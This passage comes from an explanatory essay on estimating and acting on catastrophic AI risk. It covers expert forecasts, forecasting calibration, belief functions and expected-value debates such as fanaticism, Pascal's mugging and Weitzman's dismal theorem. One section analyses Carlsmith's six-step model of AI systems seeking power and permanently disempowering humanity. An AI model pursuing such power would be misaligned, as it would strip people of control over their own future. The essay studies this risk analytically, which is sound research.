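The panel didn't make that forecast. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for a joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. If every catastrophe also counted as a case of dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. If the 18 risks instead formed six independent groups of three, each group had a 10% chance of catastrophe, and any catastrophe counted under all three headings in its group, the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The published averages are compatible with all of these figures.

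The definitions overlap considerably. An AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6%, covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, so the same case could count a third time. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also lists inequality as a separate risk, although its definition of "power centralization" includes increased inequality.

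The definition of "catastrophic" was also broad. It included any outcome that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would have met the financial threshold. So would fraud costing $20 billion a year, if participants added up the losses over five years. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally severe values each death at $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. The extinction tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, so its much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, don't contradict the Delphi results.

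The panel may also have been unusually worried, because some participants had put themselves forward and specialists in a risk may be more concerned about it than other people. Even one very high answer can raise an average a lot. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. The study is therefore better for comparing risks than for predicting how many catastrophes will happen.

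### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) broke the risk into parts to estimate it. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that can plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, including extinction or a permanent loss of control.

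He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own figures in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
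| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** |

None of Lifland's estimates for the individual steps is more than twice Carlsmith's, but his total is almost six times as high. Carlsmith's own total ranged from 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that the reviewers' median was 9.15%, but some reviewers were reluctant to accept the six steps at all.

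Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give too low an estimate. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the total too much. If six steps each have a 99% chance, the total should be 94%, but someone who gives each step 90% will get 53%. People may also fail to imagine how much the earlier steps would change the chances of the later ones. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance each. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he first appeared.

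Carlsmith acknowledges these problems. He adds that if his figures for the six steps are right, his total is a lower bound on the risk he is estimating, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six being true. But he notes that a direct estimate can have the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things would have to go wrong.

Others object to framing the question as a chain of failures. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach with that of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions could cause the catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls 5% much too low. For example, if humanity stays safe only when four separate things go right, each with a 70% chance, the chance of safety is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance of catastrophe is 76%. Lifland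 similarly thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy such dangerous systems. Carlsmith agrees that this state matters, but says estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in many other problems, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates makes a case for lower estimates. He surveyed 42 people about a similar chain of steps, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. But Bates argues that when people are very unsure about each step, one low value is enough to make the whole risk low. After accounting for this uncertainty, his best estimate was 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

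A smaller example shows the effect. Suppose there are three steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But the risk is below 1% in half of the possible cases and 73% in one case in eight. Bates is right that the typical case is much safer than the average suggests, but expected loss depends on the average. His result is a good reason to find out which case is real, though it doesn't show that an estimate of the average was too high.

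### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think all of these estimates are too unreliable for public policy. Most risk estimates depend on a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to supply a base rate. A car insurer, for example, can use crashes involving similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps show whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people could control it.

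Even a large dataset may not give a reliable estimate of extinction risk. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular heavy-tailed pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span only about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the fitted line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be 1,000 times lower.

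A reliable theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones because the process is purely physical. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

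The remaining way to estimate the risk is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They accept that there are biases in the other direction, but think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict what people may do. For example, a government that bans the open release of AI models owes the companies and users who lose by it a better explanation than an expert estimate of 3%.

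Professional forecasters reply that everyone makes such estimates, with or without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, but people can see from numbers how far apart their estimates are. Two people who put the risk at 10% and at one in a million might still agree that an AI-enabled attack on the US power grid should raise both estimates.

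Forecasters also point out that they can update their estimates quickly when news arrives. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

This is a good argument for stating beliefs as numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. Forecasters considering Ukraine could draw on many earlier wars and troop movements, and they found out within weeks what happened. Forecasts of extinction have neither comparable precedents nor quick feedback. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a limit, because a risk that nobody can estimate may be large or small.

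### Calibration and one-off events

Forecasters can earn trust without explaining their methods if their past predictions were accurate. One test is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that a perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In forecasting tournaments, the combined predictions of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of other forecasters 0.195. Those tournaments used clearly defined questions, which the paper contrasts with the messiness of real decisions.

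A single event provides almost no evidence about calibration. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% will get a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts' estimate of 3% will get 0.0009. Both are close to the perfect score of 0 because both groups thought extinction unlikely. If AI has caused human extinction, nobody will be alive to score the estimates. An observer would need about 100 similar planets to tell the two estimates apart. The chance of at least one extinction among them would be 95% if the risk on each planet were 3%, and 32% if it were 0.38%.

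Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million questions under logarithmic scoring and about a trillion under Brier scoring.

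Those totals are so large because 99% of the questions don't distinguish between the two forecasters. An evaluator who looked only at the questions that the second forecaster put at 1% would need about 3,000 of them. Around 15 of the events would happen instead of the expected 30. Such questions make up 1% of the total, so about 300,000 in all would be enough. Exaggerated rare risks are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but only for kinds of events that come up thousands of times.

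The scoring rule can also raise estimates. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone who thinks the chance is anywhere between one in a million and 1% therefore has a reason to choose the higher end.

The 2022 tournament partly avoided the long wait for results by rewarding people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This method has worked well on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where forecasters could improve their estimates by studying the evidence. When there is little evidence to study, forecasters may find it easiest to predict others' answers by starting from a figure everyone already knows. The tournament's published medians are now such a figure, so participants in a future tournament might agree partly because they started from those medians.

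### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored within a few years. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in which people predicted AI performance on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The superforecasters were furthest off and made the same mistake in the second year, though machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by then. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the best predictions.

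Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to superforecasters, if to anyone, because earlier research found them more accurate than subject specialists. Steinhardt's results suggest that specialists are more accurate about AI progress, which weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the specialists' 3%.

However, they don't show that the 3% is right. Predicting a test score is very different from predicting what people will do with the AI system that achieves it. In FRI's biosecurity studies, forecasters underestimated how soon AI could do well on a virology test, but overestimated novices' ability to use it in the laboratory.

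Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the question is clear. Their example is a Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, to which the crowd gave a 96% probability. They agree with the forecast, but only because the question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they don't consider much help for policy.

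A forecaster's good record on AI milestones should add some weight to their estimate for Carlsmith's first step, about when advanced AI becomes feasible. It should add much less to their estimate for his fifth, about whether humanity could recover after AI systems had done $1 trillion in damage, because nobody has a record on questions like that. Lifland and Carlsmith give the same figure for the first step, but the fifth is one of their largest disagreements.

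### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks experts should report their evidence and their ignorance separately, rather than combine them in a single probability. He proposes using *evidence theory*, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, in which each expert divides 100% among evidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), evidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). *Belief* in the catastrophe is C. *Plausibility* is C + I, which is everything except the evidence against it.

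For his die with one star, two blanks and three hidden faces, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. The probability comes from the visible faces alone:

C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3

Lohn uses a courtroom example to explain why belief in a claim and belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 100%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the jury has 80% belief in that person's guilt. The other 20% isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness might still be right.

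The same formula shows how much a probability can hide. Lohn gives two ways in which an expert could arrive at the concerned group's 25%:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

More research would probably change the second expert's estimate much more than the first's. The concerned and skeptical groups could even agree completely on the evidence for a catastrophe and still give different probabilities. If C is 0.0005 for both, the probability is 0.1% when N is 0.4995 and 25% when N is 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups' stated reasons suggest that they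 also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. Nobody can work out the three numbers from a single probability without asking the experts for more information.

The formula is also open to question because it leaves out ignorance. The second expert's 25% therefore depends on the ratio between two tiny amounts of evidence. Most people who knew that little would rely on general knowledge, such as how rarely predicted catastrophes happen, and might give a much lower figure.

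Combining several experts' judgements is harder. Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against it or ignorance, whether the experts have separate evidence, and what to do when they conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. If the experts have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average.

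| How the analyst treats the two answers | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance, separate evidence | 32% | 100% |
| Remainder is evidence against, separate evidence, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Remainder is evidence against, separate evidence, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Remainder is evidence against, same evidence, logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's rule gives a figure below both experts' answers because it treats the experts as independent sources who each consider a catastrophe unlikely. The same two statements can produce a belief of anything from 3% to 32%, depending on the method. Lohn calls this variety of methods and results an important shortcoming. He also says that experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. His main aim, he says, is to communicate risk better rather than to predict it more accurately.

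Under his method, a policymaker must also decide how to act on the gap between belief and plausibility. Suppose the possible loss is $10 billion and the only adviser is the second expert in the earlier table. Multiplying the loss by that expert's belief gives $10 million, while using plausibility gives $9.97 billion. A policymaker who always used belief would do little about any danger without precedent. Always using plausibility would mean spending heavily on every danger that nobody had yet ruled out.

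## Expected value when the stakes are extreme

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, they would still have to decide how much to give up to reduce it. The usual method is to compare the cost of a safeguard with the expected loss it prevents. This works well for harms such as fraud and car crashes. People disagree about whether it still works when the loss is enormous, irreversible and very unlikely.

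### Why averages work for frequent harms

In the earlier fraud example, a million users together lose about $10 million a year, and losses vary little from year to year. A filter that costs $3 million a year and stops half of the fraud would therefore leave the company and its users about $2 million better off every year. If the filter turns out to stop only a quarter of the fraud, the company will notice within weeks and can drop it.

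Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) sets out the general argument for choosing the option with the highest expected value. If someone faces the same choice many times and the results are independent, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value, so this is a good policy in the long run. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer this policy for a long series of decisions.

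Comparing costs with deaths requires a price for reducing the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists would put the *value of a statistical life* at $10 million. On that basis, a braking system that prevents ten deaths is worth buying for $60 million but not for $200 million. The figure applies only to small changes in risk, since someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would not agree to die for $10 million.

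People often object that expected value does not account for who is harmed. A hundred wrongful arrests count the same whether they are spread across a city or all in one neighbourhood. How much people will pay to reduce a risk also depends on their income. If poorer people could pay only $20 for the same reduction in risk, their statistical lives would be valued at $2 million each, and exposing them to the danger would look cheaper.

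Regulators can deal with part of this by assigning a harm the same value whoever suffers it, or by counting harms to people who are already badly off more heavily. They would still be calculating an expected value, but with different values for the outcomes. It is harder to answer the complaint that the people who bear a risk often get none of the benefit and never agreed to it, because showing that a product saves more people than it kills doesn't make it fair to those it kills.

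### When there is only one try

The argument from the long run assumes enough decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson describes an objection by the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that people live only once and make too few decisions for this to happen. If an action has a 1-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit, a person would have to take about three million such actions to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, where the concern is how well the whole world goes. Countless people make decisions, so even long shots will eventually succeed if enough people take them.

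That reply is weaker for human extinction, because the first loss ends the series. Suppose a civilisation can repeatedly take a gamble with a 99% chance of doubling its wealth and a 1% chance of destroying the civilisation. Each gamble raises its expected wealth by 98%. After 500 gambles its expected wealth is enormous, but the chance that it has survived is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

A civilisation can refuse such gambles and still be consistent. Under expected *utility* theory, people give each outcome a number for how much it should count in their decisions, then average those numbers. They can decide that doubling their wealth counts for far less than losing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It lists four major challenges to the theory, including unbounded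 value and imprecise probabilities. An AI catastrophe could involve both.

### The size of the future

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

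Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimates how many lives that might be. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about 100 years:

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose an action reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Its expected benefit is

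10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule *maxipok* and treats it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims.

Bostrom also considers a future in which most minds run on computers, with at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He says that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But 1% of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰, ten billion times more than his figure. A reader who couldn't reproduce the figure asked about it in *help me understand this expected value calculation*. The mistake doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion, which is a reason for caution, because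 with numbers this large almost any reduction in risk looks better than almost anything else, however weak the evidence for it.

The result depends much more on Bostrom's moral assumptions. He assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today would value the same 10⁻⁸ reduction at 80 lives instead of 100 million. At $10 million per life, the reduction would still be worth $800 million.

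### Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain heaven if they were right. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes Pascal's mugging, a version of this argument without infinite rewards that Yudkowsky proposed in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009.

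Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use hidden powers to kill 10¹⁵ people in another universe if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real. The expected loss from refusing is 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹², or 1,000 lives, so you should apparently pay. If you lower the probability to 10⁻²⁰, the stranger can raise the number of victims to 10³⁰.

One reply is that bigger threats are less believable. If a threat to ten times as many people is at most a tenth as likely to be real, the stranger gains nothing by raising the number. This is a sensible way to treat muggers, who can invent any number, but it helps less with Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which he based on how long the Earth will probably remain habitable.

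### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the view that a chance of enough value, however tiny the chance, is better than any certain but finite benefit. In his example, you can either give $2,000 to a malaria charity that will certainly save one life, or fund research that has a minuscule chance of letting vast numbers of people live happily in the distant future, as minds running on an exotic form of matter. A fanatic would fund the research even if the chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, provided enough lives were at stake. Wilkinson finds this as counterintuitive as most people do, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

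*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid concluding that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh a near-certain loss. Imagine you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems worth making, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

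You can respond in only three ways. You can be *reckless* and accept every trade. You can be *timid* and refuse at some point, even though the next ticket offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. This third option abandons transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

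Recklessness has odd results even without the devil. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximised expected lives saved would swap any result, however good, for another try at the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar gambles exist for every reckless theory and that, on very weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit.

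Timidity usually means setting a ceiling on value, so that extra years or lives count for less and less. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives you 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra years, so on this view you should choose the first toss.

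A ceiling also makes distant events matter, because the value of saving a life today would depend on how close the world already was to the ceiling, and therefore on how many good lives there had been in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem even without a ceiling. Suppose you think saving one life for certain is at least as good as a 1-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. You are also unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and your uncertainty has a sufficiently heavy tail, on a scale of a million lives or more. If you add that unknown amount to the total for each option, the gamble can have at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. On almost any theory, you should then choose the gamble. Yet you know that if you learned exactly how much good there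 had been in the Indus Valley, you would no longer think the gamble was better, whatever the amount.

This is a strange result, though Wilkinson accepts that people may know enough about the ancient world that their uncertainty doesn't have the required shape. He also argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, but not to think that fanaticism is right.

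Monton's simpler proposal, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This lets people refuse the mugger, but the result can depend on how someone describes the risk. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic can also be described as 1,000 possible pandemics with a 1-in-a-million chance each. If you ignore anything below 1 in 100,000, you count the risk under the first description but not under the second.

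Beckstead and Thomas consider a repaired version that ignores only the most extreme results at each end of the range. It avoids the problem of description but still has a sharp threshold, so saving one life with a probability just above the threshold would be better than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore small probabilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. The risks also add up. If a million developers each ignore an independent 1-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

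*Against Anti-Fanaticism* proposes a middle position in which people may decline to rank a long shot against a certain benefit. This avoids calling either choice wrong, but gives no guidance to a government that has to choose between them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists found a related problem in research on climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that expected loss can be unbounded even if disasters become steadily less likely as they get worse.

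He first argues that ignorance makes tails heavier. Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve with a known average. If an analyst also knows the standard deviation, the probability of a result more than six standard deviations above the average is about 1 in a billion. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from five observations, the true value may be much larger than the estimate. The probability of a result more than six estimated standard deviations above the average is then about 1 in 1,100. More data would reduce this effect, but nobody has data on conditions far outside human experience.

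The second part is an assumption about how bad poverty is. In many economic models, the loss grows without limit as people's consumption falls towards zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version of the theorem. Let c be consumption. Near zero, suppose the probability of ending up at about c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a heavier tail. Suppose also that the loss is proportional to c^(1−α), where a larger α means a stronger aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite only if

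k + 2 > α

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the expected loss is finite, because each halving of consumption adds half as much to it as the halving before. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, each halving adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Every policy that leaves some risk of zero consumption then has an infinite expected loss, and a cost-benefit analysis can't distinguish between them.

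Nordhaus concludes that the dismal theorem holds only if the loss has no limit and either the tail is very heavy or the aversion to risk is very strong. He thinks an unlimited loss is unrealistic. A society that considered zero consumption infinitely bad, for example, would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He also examines past collapses in consumption and finds that their tail doesn't appear heavy enough for the theorem to apply. He had already concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

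Weitzman avoids the infinity by giving the survival of civilisation a very large but finite value, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

The basic ideas hold despite Nordhaus's criticism. Suppose a disaster that kills ten times as many people is always a tenth as likely. Then disasters that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute as much to expected deaths as those that kill between 100 million and a billion. An analyst who counted only disasters that kill up to a million people would miss more than half of the expected deaths, even though the total is finite.

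Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best, however much they add to the expected loss.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Bostrom's argument exaggerates the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. A person saved from one danger can still die of another, and so can humanity. Suppose every century is worth v and has the same probability r of ending in extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the probability of extinction by f × r, so the benefit is

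(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Even eliminating this century's risk completely would be worth only as much as one century. If centuries become steadily more valuable (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the benefit rises to f × v/r, where f is the fraction of this century's risk removed and r is the risk per century. Thorstad's post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre also gives this result. At a risk of 20% per century, the benefit is at most five times the value of the present century.

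In the simpler model, Bostrom's figure of a billion people at a time means about a billion lives per century. With a 20% risk every century, the expected future is worth about 5 billion lives, so reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives on average instead of 100 million.

Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the risk becoming very low later on. If it fell to 1 in a million per century after this one, the same reduction would be worth about 10 million lives. People who accept the argument can argue that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be safer once it learns to control new technologies. That may be true, but it is a prediction about millions of centuries, and a high risk today is no evidence for it. In *Summary*, an overview of Thorstad's paper, Harris notes the surprising implication that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk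 is lower.

Thorstad begins *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* by pointing out that risk accumulates over time. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts 10 million centuries, but even at a risk of 1 in a million per century, it would have only about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting that long.

Thorstad's objections apply to the value of the distant future. They don't reduce the harm to people who are alive today.

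### Whether a 1% risk needs Pascal's reasoning

Many people who worry about AI say their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or on future generations. If the chance of extinction is 1% or more, as many surveyed experts think, it is an ordinary risk, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive means 80 million expected deaths.

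This is a good reply to anyone who calls all concern about AI a Pascal's mugging. But the value of an action depends on how much it changes the risk:

expected benefit = (risk without the action − risk with it) × loss

Suppose the risk is 3% and a $10 billion research programme would reduce it to 2%. Counting only people alive today, the programme would save 80 million lives on average, at $125 each. If a $1 million donation buys a proportional share of this reduction, it lowers the risk by 1 in a million and saves 8,000 lives on average. If 10,000 such donors each refused because their own chance of making the difference was too small, the programme's 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe would be lost.

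All of this depends on the programme reducing the risk from 3% to 2%, and the 3% estimate is not evidence that it would. Suppose the programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. The expected reduction is 0.002 percentage points, or 160,000 lives saved. If the two chances are swapped, the expected result is 160,000 more deaths. No experiment could distinguish 51% from 49% here, so the calculation gives a large expected effect without showing whether the programme would save lives or lose them.

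An estimate of how much a safeguard would change the risk is therefore more useful for making a decision than an estimate of the risk itself. The experts who forecast AI-enabled epidemics estimated this change for stronger safeguards, including screening of DNA orders. Their estimate is still a judgment, but unlike a claim to have reduced the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, it has parts that researchers can check, for example by testing how often DNA companies catch a dangerous order.

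### Other ways to choose

Some decision rules depend less on a single probability. Suppose a government must choose between an unrestricted release of a powerful AI system, which would bring $20 billion in benefits, and a limited release, which would bring $12 billion. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and limiting the release would halve its probability. Three models of the risk give very different probabilities of catastrophe after an unrestricted release.

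| Model | Chance of catastrophe, unrestricted | Expected result, unrestricted | Expected result, limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.01% | +$19.9 billion | +$11.95 billion |
| Medium risk | 1% | +$10 billion | +$7 billion |
| High risk | 10% | −$80 billion | −$38 billion |

Of the four rules, two then favor one policy and two favor the other. To calculate expected value, suppose the government assigns weights of 60%, 30% and 10% to the low, medium and high models.

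| Rule | What it compares | Unrestricted | Limited | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | weighted average result | +$6.9 billion | +$5.5 billion | unrestricted |
| Maximin | worst possible outcome | −$980 billion | −$988 billion | unrestricted |
| Precaution | highest chance of catastrophe in any model | 10% | 5% | limited |
| Robust choice | largest regret in any model | $42 billion | $7.95 billion | limited |

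The expected values are close. The weights imply an average chance of catastrophe of 1.3% after an unrestricted release, and the limited release would become the better choice if that chance rose above 1.6%. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the gap between these two figures.

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. Here it favours the more dangerous policy, even though it sounds cautious. Catastrophe is possible under both policies and maximin ignores how likely it is, so it favours the one that brings in $8 billion more before the catastrophe. Bostrom rejects maximin for a similar reason. Nobody can completely rule out extinction, so the worst case is always extinction, and people who followed the rule would do whatever was best if extinction were imminent.

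*Precaution* has many versions. The one in the table is to choose the policy with the lower chance of catastrophe if a credible model shows a serious danger. According to BSI Economics' *Why should economists pay attention to extreme climate change scenarios?*, Weitzman thought his theorem justified a general principle of this kind. This version ignores benefits, so it would still favour the limited release if an unrestricted one brought $200 billion and had the better expected result in all three models. It also gives no clear answer if both policies could cause a catastrophe in different ways.

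*Robust choice* means looking for a policy that does reasonably well in every model. One method is to minimise the largest regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best alternative in the same model. If the high-risk model is right, the unrestricted release does $42 billion worse than the limited one. The limited release's largest regret is $7.95 billion, which occurs if the low-risk model is right. The government doesn't have to weight the models, which is an advantage when experts can't agree on the weights.

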